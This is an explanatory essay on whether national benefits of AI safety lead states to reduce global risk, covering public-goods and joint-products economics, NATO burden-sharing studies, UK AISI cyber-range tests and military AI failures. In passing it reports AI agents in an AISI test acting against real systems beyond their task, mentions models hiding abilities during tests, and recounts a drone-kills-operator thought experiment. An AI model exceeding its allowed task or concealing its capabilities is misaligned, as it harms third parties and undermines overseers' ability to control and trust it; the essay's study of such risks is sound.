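# The national benefits of AI safety and whether they lead states to reduce global risk

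## What counts as a national benefit of AI safety

AI safety is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems unlikely to cause harm. Governments pay for part of that work through research grants, public testing laboratories and regulation. Some of the benefits stay inside the country that pays, such as military software that behaves as its operators expect or a hospital network that survives a cyber attack. Other benefits reach every country, including those that paid nothing. How the benefits are divided between the country that pays and everyone else affects how much safety work any government is willing to fund.

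### What AI safety covers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Safety in this sense includes reliability, meaning that a system does its job consistently in the conditions its developers designed it for. A model that invents facts or writes faulty code is unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues found that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

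Resistance to misuse is separate from reliability, since a reliable model could still help a criminal write malware. Developers use safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Safety also includes preventing loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

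The word "security" overlaps with safety, which causes some confusion. In the technical sense, an AI system is secure if it withstands interference, such as a cyber attack or a leak of the model's code. This makes AI safer, because a thief who obtains a model can try to strip out its safeguards. Governments also use the word to mean national security, which includes preventing criminals and hostile states from misusing AI, and that is safety work too. Despite its name, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, gives its goal as advanced AI that is safe, secure and beneficial.

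### Why economists expect too little of it

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Computing time is rival because nobody else can use a set of chips while a laboratory is running a safety test on them. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Knowledge of a way around a model's safeguards is excludable because a government laboratory that discovers it can keep it secret, at least until somebody else finds it. That knowledge is not rival, since any number of people could use it at once.

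Public goods are neither rival nor excludable. A global public good benefits all countries, nobody can exclude any of them from it, and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war as examples.

Public goods are hard to finance because countries can free ride, which means benefiting from others' contributions while making none. Suppose ten similar countries can each pay 3 units for a safety measure that is worth 1 unit to every country, including the one that pays. Each measure is worth 10 units in total, but the country that pays for it gets only 1 unit back and ends up 2 worse off. If each country considers only its own gains and losses, none will pay, even though each would have spent 3 units and received 10 if all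 had paid.

Within a country, the government can solve this problem by taxing everyone and supplying the good itself, but no body can do the same to governments. An early essay by the research group AI Impacts (2016) drew the usual conclusion that, without a world government, countries supply goods such as lower carbon emissions or a lower risk of human extinction only in part or not at all.

The same essay adds a qualification from the economist Scott Barrett. Some global public goods need only one capable supplier. A country that can deflect an asteroid, for example, will probably do it for its own sake. Others, such as nuclear non-proliferation, are much harder to secure because they depend on many countries each holding back from something they want. AI Impacts put the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI in the first group, because one country's solution could serve all.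 It put avoiding a race, and avoiding a grab for the benefits, in the second. The essay assumed that governments would lead AI development, whereas companies have led it so far. The distinction is still useful, because the pessimistic prediction is stronger for restraint than for research.

### The Oxford and Carnegie paper

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* applies these ideas to AI more fully than the other works discussed here. Its sixteen authors come from research groups at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere, and they note that not all of them agree with every point.

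Blomquist and colleagues begin from the standard argument that markets supply too little safety because a developer bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only some of the benefit. Governments are also tempted to rely on others, and rivalry makes this worse. A state may hesitate to spend heavily on safety if it fears that a competitor will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back on safety, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

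They then separate the good from the tools that produce it. The good is a world in which AI systems are safe and controllable, and it is hard to see how anyone could exclude others from it. The tools include testing frameworks, technical standards and trained staff. Many of these are excludable, and some are rival, since an expert who works for one government is not working for another. So a state may keep a safety tool private to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing it would make AI safer for everyone.

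States have another reason to hoard safety research: it is often hard to separate from capability research. Blomquist and colleagues list some safety work that is easy to separate, including testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. But making a system more reliable also makes it more useful, and research into aligning advanced models with human intentions requires a deep understanding of how to build them. A government that publishes such work may help a rival build better AI.

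The authors also warn that their own framing of safety as everyone's responsibility could excuse the few countries and companies that build advanced AI, and that poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development. They briefly acknowledge that a great power might supply some of the good out of self-interest, and that domestic safety rules have sometimes become international ones.

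This paper is conceptual and ends with a list of research questions. It contains no measurements of what any state has spent on safety or gained from it. Its claim that safety measures naturally protect people beyond the jurisdiction that created them also seems too strong. The claim holds for a published method for inspecting a model's inner workings, but mostly not for a hospital in Leeds repairing its own servers.

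### One test, several beneficiaries

A government test of a model's hacking ability shows how the benefits of a single measure can split. AISI runs such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It places a model in a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and records how far the model's attack gets.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

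So AISI built harder ranges. The hardest to date, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

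AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the test measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Help Net Security also reported that the network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so real networks may be harder to attack. However, AISI described its findings as a floor on the models' abilities, since a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

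The British government gains most directly from AISI's testing. AISI often has access to models before their launch, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes, and this can give officials a head start on attackers. AISI also builds a staff who know how to run these tests, and the government can call on them when the next model arrives. The NCSC drew directly on the December results in its advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists what Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to do, including fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and taking offline old systems they cannot patch or monitor. Although anyone in the world can read that advice, Britain benefits when a British council follows it and makes its network safer.

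A country's AI safety work also benefits its allies. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST, the US standards agency, published the results in July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Governments that test together can divide the work and compare findings before publishing them.

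The rest of the world gets what AISI publishes. A bank in Brazil can use the December results to judge its own defences, and OpenAI can use them to decide how tightly to restrict its models. The global benefit depends on what people do with the information, since measuring a dangerous capability does not remove it.

Safety measures can also have harmful effects across borders. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to mimic the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work with real-time monitoring and tighter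 controls on internet access. The incident fell well short of loss of control as defined above, because AISI was able to stop and change its tests.

### National private benefits and the question they raise

Economists call a good like the AISI test an impure public good, meaning that providing it yields one benefit for the provider alone and another that others share. When the provider is a state, the benefit it alone receives is a national private benefit, meaning a gain from its own safety effort that it keeps whether or not other states make any effort. "Private" here means private to the country, so better protection against hackers can count even though it may be a public good within Britain that millions of people enjoy. A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe does not count, because Britain would enjoy it just as much if another country had done the work.

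Such a benefit changes the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the safety measure still costs 3 units and gives 1 unit to each of the ten countries, but now also gives 2.5 units to the country that pays for it. That country receives 3.5 units for the 3 it spends, so it goes ahead even if no other country contributes, and the prediction that nobody pays no longer holds. The other nine countries each get their unit for free. It is less clear how far this applies to real governments, because a state can often choose between measures and may prefer one that gives it the 2.5 units and gives the rest of the world nothing.

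Four national benefits come up most often in the case for AI safety:

- Armed forces and intelligence agencies get AI systems that they can rely on in operations.
- Citizens and infrastructure get protection from AI-enabled attacks, fraud and accidents.
- Domestic companies get a market in which people trust AI enough to buy and use it; Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode that trust and slow adoption.
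- The government gets influence over international rules, which AISI openly pursues when it describes working with developers and other governments to shape global policymaking.

British policy in late 2026 can be read as evidence either that these benefits lead governments to reduce global catastrophic risk or that they lead them to reduce only the risk at home. Global catastrophic risk means the risk of worldwide harm, including mass death and permanent loss of human control. Haigh's advice was about hardening organisations' own networks. A day before AISI published its December results, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the world had reached a tipping point on AI. The Jakarta Post reported that he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and that he hoped for a global agreement. Such a promise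 is easy to make, and it is too early to know what will come of it.

Protecting a country from AI risks may not lead it to reduce global risk. Blomquist and colleagues expect that presenting AI safety as a matter of national security would bring it more attention and money, but could also narrow the range of risks that governments consider and make international cooperation harder. If every organisation in Britain followed the NCSC's advice in full, the chance of a developer abroad losing control of its own model would stay about the same.

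## How a national benefit changes what a state contributes

In the earlier example, a country only decided whether to pay for a 3-unit safety measure on its own, and it did so once it kept 2.5 units of benefit for itself. Real governments also decide how much to do, such as how many AI models to test and how many researchers to hire. Economists study such choices with the joint-products model, which they have tested mainly on military alliances. In this model, national benefits lead states to do more safety work, but they do not necessarily close the gap between what states do and what would be best for all of them together.

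### The joint-products model

Joint products are the private and shared benefits that a single activity produces together. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out how they change what a buyer chooses. Their buyer is an individual consumer, but they apply the model to countries in an alliance too, and it also fits a government deciding how many AI models to test for dangerous capabilities. It uses four quantities:

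- q is the amount of the activity, here the number of models the government tests.
- p is the cost of one more test, including staff and computing time.
- β (beta) is the amount of private benefit from each test, such as warnings that help the government protect its own networks.
- γ (gamma) is the amount of shared benefit from each test, such as published findings that developers anywhere can use to improve their safeguards.

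The government also puts a value on each kind of benefit, meaning the most it would pay for a little more of it. It keeps testing until the cost of one more test equals the value of what it gets back:

p = β × (value of the private benefit) + γ × (value of the shared benefit)

Suppose a test costs £1 million and yields two warnings and one published finding. If the government values each warning at £300,000 and the finding at £100,000, the test would return £700,000, so the government does not run it. If each warning is worth £450,000, the test would return £1 million, just enough to make it worth running. Each additional warning is usually worth less than the last, so at some point the government stops testing.

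As in the earlier ten-country example, the government does not count what other countries gain from the shared benefit. At the amount that is best for all the countries together, the cost of one more unit equals the sum of its value to each country. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this condition to defence spending.

Cornes and Sandler call the resulting shortfall easy riding, which means contributing less than the jointly best amount because others' contributions also benefit you. They prefer the term to "free riding" because most parties contribute something to public goods.

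### Five identical states

A worked case shows what a private benefit does to the shortfall. The numbers are invented for illustration. Five identical states each choose an amount of safety effort q, and Q is the total effort of all five. Each state's payoff is:

aq − q²/2 + 4Q − 10q

The first term is the private benefit, worth *a* per unit of the state's own effort. Each unit costs 10, and the q²/2 term makes each additional unit less worthwhile than the last. The term 4Q is the shared benefit, which gives each of the five states 4 for every unit of effort, whichever state makes it.

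A state acting alone gains a + 4 − 10 − q from a little more effort. It adds effort until this gain reaches zero, so it chooses q = a − 6, or no effort if a is below 6. If the five states decided together, they would count the 4 units of shared benefit once for each state, for a total of 20. The gain from a little more effort would then be a + 20 − 10 − q, and they would choose q = a + 10.

| Private benefit (a) | Effort per state, acting alone | Jointly best effort per state | Gap | Payoff each state loses by not acting jointly |
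|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 16 | 128 |
| 16 | 10 | 26 | 16 | 128 |

Doubling the private benefit from 8 to 16 multiplies each state's effort by five and leaves every state much better off. But the gap between that effort and the jointly best effort stays at 16, because the larger private benefit raises both by the same amount. The gap arises because each unit of effort also gives the other four states a total benefit of 4 × 4 = 16, which a state acting alone ignores however much it gains at home.

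A small private benefit can even widen the gap between what states do and what would be jointly best. As the benefit *a* rises from 0 to 6, the jointly best effort rises from 10 to 16, but the states still do nothing because the benefit is too small for any one of them to start the work.

Cornes and Sandler propose measuring easy riding by dividing actual effort by the jointly best effort, so a lower number means more easy riding. This index rises from 0 to 11% to 38% across the three cases above, but they warn that it does not measure welfare. As the last column of the table shows, each state loses 128 by not acting jointly whether the index is 11% or 38%.

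The same caution applies to the excludable share, the proportion of an activity's total benefit that the provider can keep from others. In the example, each unit of effort yields a benefit of *a* at home and 20 spread across all five states, so the excludable share is 0, 29% and 44% in the three cases. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, argue that as this share approaches 100%, each country's spending comes closer to the best amount. That is right, but the share can rise in two ways. The private benefit can grow, which raises effort but leaves the gap of 16 in place. The shared benefit can also shrink to nothing, which closes the gap because the activity no longer benefits other states.

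### How one state's effort changes another's

In the five-state example, each unit of shared benefit is always worth 4, so a state's contribution does not depend on how much the others do, though it usually would. If American testers have already found and published a new model's main weaknesses, a British test of the same model adds less, and the British government may spend its money elsewhere. In the extreme case, β is zero and the activity has no private benefit. Cornes and Sandler show that, provided a state's demand for safety does not change as it becomes better off, each unit of effort by an identical state then leads it to cut its own by a whole unit, so the total does not rise.

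A private benefit weakens a state's tendency to do less when others do more, because the state cannot get that benefit from anyone else's effort. The tendency can even reverse if the private and shared benefits are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other worth more. Suppose American researchers publish a method for detecting when a model hides its abilities during a test. British tests that use the method produce better warnings for British networks, so the British government has a reason to run more of them.

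When other states do more, two effects determine whether a state does more or less itself. Extra shared benefit from abroad makes the state's private benefit more valuable, which matters more when β is large. It also makes further shared benefit less valuable, which matters more when γ is large. The state raises its own effort if the first effect outweighs the second. Cornes and Sandler add another reason it may do so. Free safety from abroad works like extra income, and the state may spend some of that on more safety.

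States that encourage each other in this way can still fall well short of the jointly best effort. Suppose each unit of effort by the others adds 0.05 to a state's private benefit in the example of five states with a = 8. Acting alone, each state then chooses 2.5 units instead of 2, but the jointly best effort rises from 18 to 30 because every unit also makes the other states' work more valuable. Complementarity stops the states from cutting back in response to each other, but it widens the gap between the effort they choose and the effort that would be jointly best.

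The gap also depends on the number of states. With ten states in the original example instead of five, it would be 36. Cornes and Sandler show that a larger group does not always mean more easy riding. Easy riding can fall as a group grows if there are strong complements, or if everyone reaches a point where they have as much of the shared benefit as they want. The two conclude that when an activity has joint products, a larger group may make the problem better or worse.

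They also found that identical contributors can contribute different amounts. If each cuts back sharply when the other does more, one can end up contributing most of the total while the other contributes little, and neither has a reason to change. Two countries with equally good testing laboratories could therefore make very unequal contributions.

### The NATO evidence

Economists can test these ideas against decades of comparable budgets from NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries. Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that an alliance's defence is a pure public good for its members, and predicted that large allies would pay a disproportionate share of the cost. If a large country and a small one face the same enemy, the large country wants more defence because it has more to protect. In the simplest version of the model, once the large country has bought the defence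 it wants, the small country already has more than it would have bought for itself, so it spends nothing.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by the size of their economies and by the percentage of national income they spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7%. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was statistically significant, but the estimate is rough because it covers only 14 countries.

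Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the group but the second-highest defence burden, at 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, then its colony, and no ally was going to do that for it. Olson and Zeckhauser used Portugal to illustrate what they called non-collective benefits, which lead countries to keep larger forces and so make the underprovision less severe. They drew the odd conclusion that allies that grow suspicious of one another may end up with larger forces in total, because each has more private reasons to arm, although they will coordinate those forces less well.

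Later economists made such private benefits central to their analysis. Sandler and Murdoch divide the output of military spending into three kinds. Nuclear deterrence protects every ally at once. Conventional forces protect allies only where a government deploys them, and spreading them along a longer border leaves each stretch weaker. Some spending helps only the country that pays, such as Britain's spending on its garrison in the Falkland Islands. The share of benefits that a country can withhold from its allies therefore depends on the kind of war the alliance is preparing for.

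A change in NATO's doctrine made it possible to test this prediction. Until 1966 NATO relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, mostly by the United States. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine of meeting an attack at a similar level before escalating. European countries now needed armies that could hold out at the start of a war, so they kept more of the benefit of their own military spending. Conventional and nuclear forces also became complements, because the doctrine used them in sequence.

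The studies that Sandler and Murdoch reviewed broadly fit this account. They found that larger allies carried significantly heavier burdens up to 1966, but in almost every later year they found no significant relation between size and burden. The timing fits less neatly, though. One of the studies found the relation weakening from 1961, six years before the doctrine changed, and Cornes and Sandler, who cite supporting results from nine allies, date flexible response from 1973. Having several possible starting dates makes it easier to find one that fits the theory.

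Sandler and Murdoch then ran two tests of their own for 1990–99. The tests covered 15 allies, leaving out Iceland, and 18 in 1999, after the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined.

Their first test repeated the comparison of economic size with the share of national income spent on defence. The correlation was 0.31 in 1990, 0.05 in 1996 and 0.12 in 1999. It was not significant in any year, even when they adjusted for income per person and the length of each country's exposed borders.

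In their second test, Sandler and Murdoch checked whether countries paid in line with what they gained. As a rough measure of each ally's gain, they averaged its shares of NATO's total income, population and exposed borders, then compared the result with its share of NATO's military spending. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47% of that spending and received an estimated 1.54% of the benefit, while France paid 8.45% and received an estimated 6.39%. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks countries by the size of the mismatch and checks whether overpayers and underpayers balance out. They found no significant imbalance in any year from 1990 to 1999.

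Sandler and Murdoch conclude that allies were still paying roughly for what they received, as the joint-products model predicts when the excludable share is high. The second test supports this only weakly. With 15 countries, it could miss a real mismatch, and because it uses ranks, a very large American overpayment counts for little more than the next-largest mismatch. Harrison's university lecture slides, *The Cold War* (2019), reproduce figures calculated in the same way for 1975, when the United States received an estimated 32.0% of the benefits and paid 59.6% of the costs. Yet earlier researchers who applied the same kind of test to that year also found no significant mismatch.

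Sandler and Murdoch predicted that more of the burden would shift to NATO's largest members, because the alliance was taking on peacekeeping and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which benefit countries whether or not they contribute.

### Later findings and disputes

Instead, newer studies mostly test whether an ally spends less when the others spend more. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, found that free riding in this sense was prevalent. This is compatible with the results for the 1990s, because large and small allies can all cut back when others spend more, and the size of a country's economy would then be a poor predictor of its burden.

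Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated the size of the effect from data on 27 allies up to 2021. If all allies but one permanently raise their spending by 1%, the remaining ally cuts its own by a total of 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years. Most of the cut comes after the first year, probably because military budgets change slowly. The finding held when they excluded the United States and when they accounted for Russian spending.

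This is easy riding, but far less than the pure public good model predicts. If every unit of spending were interchangeable, an ally that spends 2 while the others spend a total of 100 would cut its budget by about half when the others add 1. These estimates imply a cut of well under 1%. Something other than the shared benefit is sustaining national budgets. Private benefits are an obvious possible explanation, but the study did not test for them.

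How much easy riding occurs also depends on what the money buys. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, covering 1991–2022, found the most free riding in equipment, less in operations and maintenance, and the least in personnel. An overall budget can hide these differences.

Todd Sandler co-wrote the 1984 model, the tests for the 1990s and both George and Sandler studies, so work by other researchers is a useful check. Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, argue that comparing a country's size with its defence burden cannot reveal free riding. The United States, unlike Denmark, has troops and interests around the world, so it would spend a larger share of its income on defence even if nobody were free riding.

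Plümper and Neumayer looked at how fast the smaller NATO allies raised their spending between 1956 and 1988 in response to American and Soviet increases. Most fell short of a full response, which they count as free riding, but the smallest allies fell no further short than the middle-sized ones. When they excluded Portugal, geography mattered more than size. Countries close to the Soviet bloc free-rode less, as one would expect if they had more at stake themselves.

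Plümper and Neumayer also doubt that weapons can be sorted into those that protect everyone and those that protect only their owner. A country with good defences of its own risks less by coming to an ally's aid, so its promise to help is more believable and the ally is safer too. They think the important factor is how far the allies' interests coincide. The model's β and γ are hard to measure if the same spending can count as either.

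NATO may also be unusual. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with small shares of the alliance's economy free-ride. One possible reason is bargaining. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* argues that negotiations among allies determine whether an alliance raises or lowers their spending. The joint-products model leaves out bargaining because it assumes that each state takes the others' effort as given.

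### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most serious problem with applying the NATO evidence to AI is that the United States and China, which both develop frontier models, are not allies. NATO's members face a common enemy and have promised to defend one another. The United States and China have made no such promise, and each treats the other's military AI as a threat.

Harrison distinguishes allies from rivals by how one country's military spending responds when the other's rises. An ally can free ride, spending less because it is now better protected, while a rival spends more. By this standard, most of the great powers before 1914 treated their official allies as rivals, and Harrison cites evidence of free riding only for France and Russia.

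When countries raise their budgets together, Cornes and Sandler treat it as a sign of complementary benefits, while Harrison treats it as a sign of rivalry. If China and the United States both spent more on AI reliability, an observer could not tell from the budgets alone whether each was building on the other's research or trying to field better weapons first.

Rivalry can also reverse the effect of a private benefit. In the five-state example, suppose each unit of effort still gives 4 to the state that makes it but now takes 2 from each of the other four, as more dependable targeting software might. A state acting alone still chooses a − 6, but the jointly best amount falls to a − 14. With a = 16, each state chooses 10 units when 2 would be best for the group, and a larger private benefit takes all of them further from zero. But a method that makes people less likely to lose control of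 an advanced system would also benefit a rival that used it.

The comparison works better between friendly governments, such as Britain and the United States, whose institutes tested Kimi K3 together. Even then, a government may not want to depend entirely on an ally. Harrison notes that Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons despite the American guarantee, because they could not be sure that the United States would honour it. A country that closes its own testing laboratory takes a similar risk by relying on another government's results.

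The model also adds up every country's effort, so a unit from one country can replace a unit from another. This is reasonable for research that anyone can use, but it poorly describes a risk that one careless developer could cause alone, because extra caution in Britain cannot make up for a lack of caution elsewhere. No figure for AI safety is comparable to a defence budget, partly because companies do much of the work and safety research overlaps with capability research.

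Finally, Cornes and Sandler hold β and γ fixed, so more of the activity always produces more of both benefits. Their model therefore leaves out the possibility, raised earlier, that a government moves its money to safety work that benefits only itself.

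## Why armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI they can predict

Military plans depend on knowing what each part of a force will do. If a commander expects a drone to hold its fire near friendly troops and it fires anyway, those troops are the first to be harmed. Reliable AI therefore brings a private benefit to the state whose forces use it.

An incident involving autonomous weapons can do harm beyond the first casualties. In a letter about these weapons, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent them from hitting American troops. He also warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American access to their bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an incident.

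Unpredictable AI is less useful even when nothing goes wrong. Intelligence agencies want AI because it can find connections that analysts miss. Fortune (2024) described a contractor's study of Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which AI far outperformed human-only analysis. But if an agency cannot tell which of a system's findings are wrong, its analysts must either recheck them all, losing much of the time they saved, or act on unchecked findings.

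### Four ways a system can fail its own side

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, requires the AI that American defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The agencies must also protect these systems from interference. These requirements correspond roughly to four kinds of failure.

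A language model can produce a fluent but false answer, which is a failure of reliability. The clearest military example is the case of the Chinese ship described below.

**Breakdown in unfamiliar conditions.** A system can work well where its designers tested it and badly elsewhere. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had run Patriot in a largely automatic mode suited to heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data, so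 it is only a partial precedent for modern AI.

Modern AI may be harder to predict than Patriot was. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that small changes in the inputs to systems that rely on statistical inference can substantially change their outputs. He added that it can be hard to work out afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

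**Manipulation by an enemy.** In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers trained a system to detect people by having it observe a squad of eight US Marines walking around, then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. They knew nothing about how the software worked and only needed to move in ways that its training data had not covered. This was an exercise, and militaries have little reason to publicise cases where a real enemy fooled their AI.

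A system may competently pursue something other than what its operators wanted. Steerability, in the memorandum's sense, means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, while controllability means being able to monitor and correct it. No case involving a fielded weapon appears to be public. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission, but he later said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. The AI agents that acted against real people during AISI's cyber testing are a better example, although they were not military systems.

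### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's false answer had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It happened that spring, during the war between the United States and Iran.

In the account relayed by Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

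Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They found that its contents came from AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation before anyone acted at sea.

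This account rests on four anonymous sources. Several outlets have repeated it, but they all rely on CNN, so they do not corroborate it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* added that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used. It is therefore hard to know whether a newer model would have avoided the mistake. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

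If the account is right, people were involved at every stage and most of them missed the error. The standard format probably made it harder to catch, because it did not show commanders that the central claim came from a chatbot. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified at the same hearing as Chapa, argued that an approval button alone does not prove human control, because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge the system. She said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

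The United States would gain from preventing such errors, because its own sailors would otherwise board the wrong ship. China would also gain, without contributing anything, as would every country that a war between the two would harm. Preventing these errors is a joint product in the sense of the previous section, and the shared benefit could be very large.

### How a military decides that a system is ready

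Assurance is evidence, from testing, analysis and monitoring, that a system will behave as required in the conditions of its use. The main rules for autonomy in American weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2012 version aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning unintended attacks on targets, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 update left the core of the policy unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

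For software that picks out enemy vehicles in video from an armed drone, the process starts with a requirement that sets out what the software must do and where. The requirement must be specific enough to test, such as "mistakes a civilian truck for a military one less than once in 1,000 sightings, in daylight, over desert", rather than "identifies vehicles accurately". Directive 3000.09 also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is much harder to measure.

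Some projects are weak at this first step. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four of them said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles are also guidance, which has less force than a directive.

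The next steps are verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the engineers built what the requirement describes, for example by inspecting the code and measuring errors on video kept out of training. Validation means checking whether the requirement describes what the troops need. Software that meets a requirement written for the desert would pass verification but fail validation if the army plans to use it in a city.

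AI now also writes some of the code that engineers have to verify. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar record attached to the report on the Chinese ship would have shown commanders where its main claim came from.

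Engineers first look for faults in developmental testing, while they can still fix them cheaply. Ordinary crews then use the finished system in realistic conditions, which is called operational testing. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, which should reveal weaknesses like the one the Marines found.

If the results are good enough, officials approve the system for a stated use. Approval to identify trucks over a desert does not extend to identifying boats in a harbour, because the evidence does not cover that use. For many autonomous weapons, the directive requires senior Pentagon officials to review the system before formal development and again before troops receive it. Some uses are exempt, such as human-supervised defence of a ship or base against a sudden missile attack.

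Monitoring continues after approval because conditions in a real war will differ from those in the tests. Three of the 10 officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps staff learn the responsible AI principles may be too short-staffed to help much. KJZZ reported that the office had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

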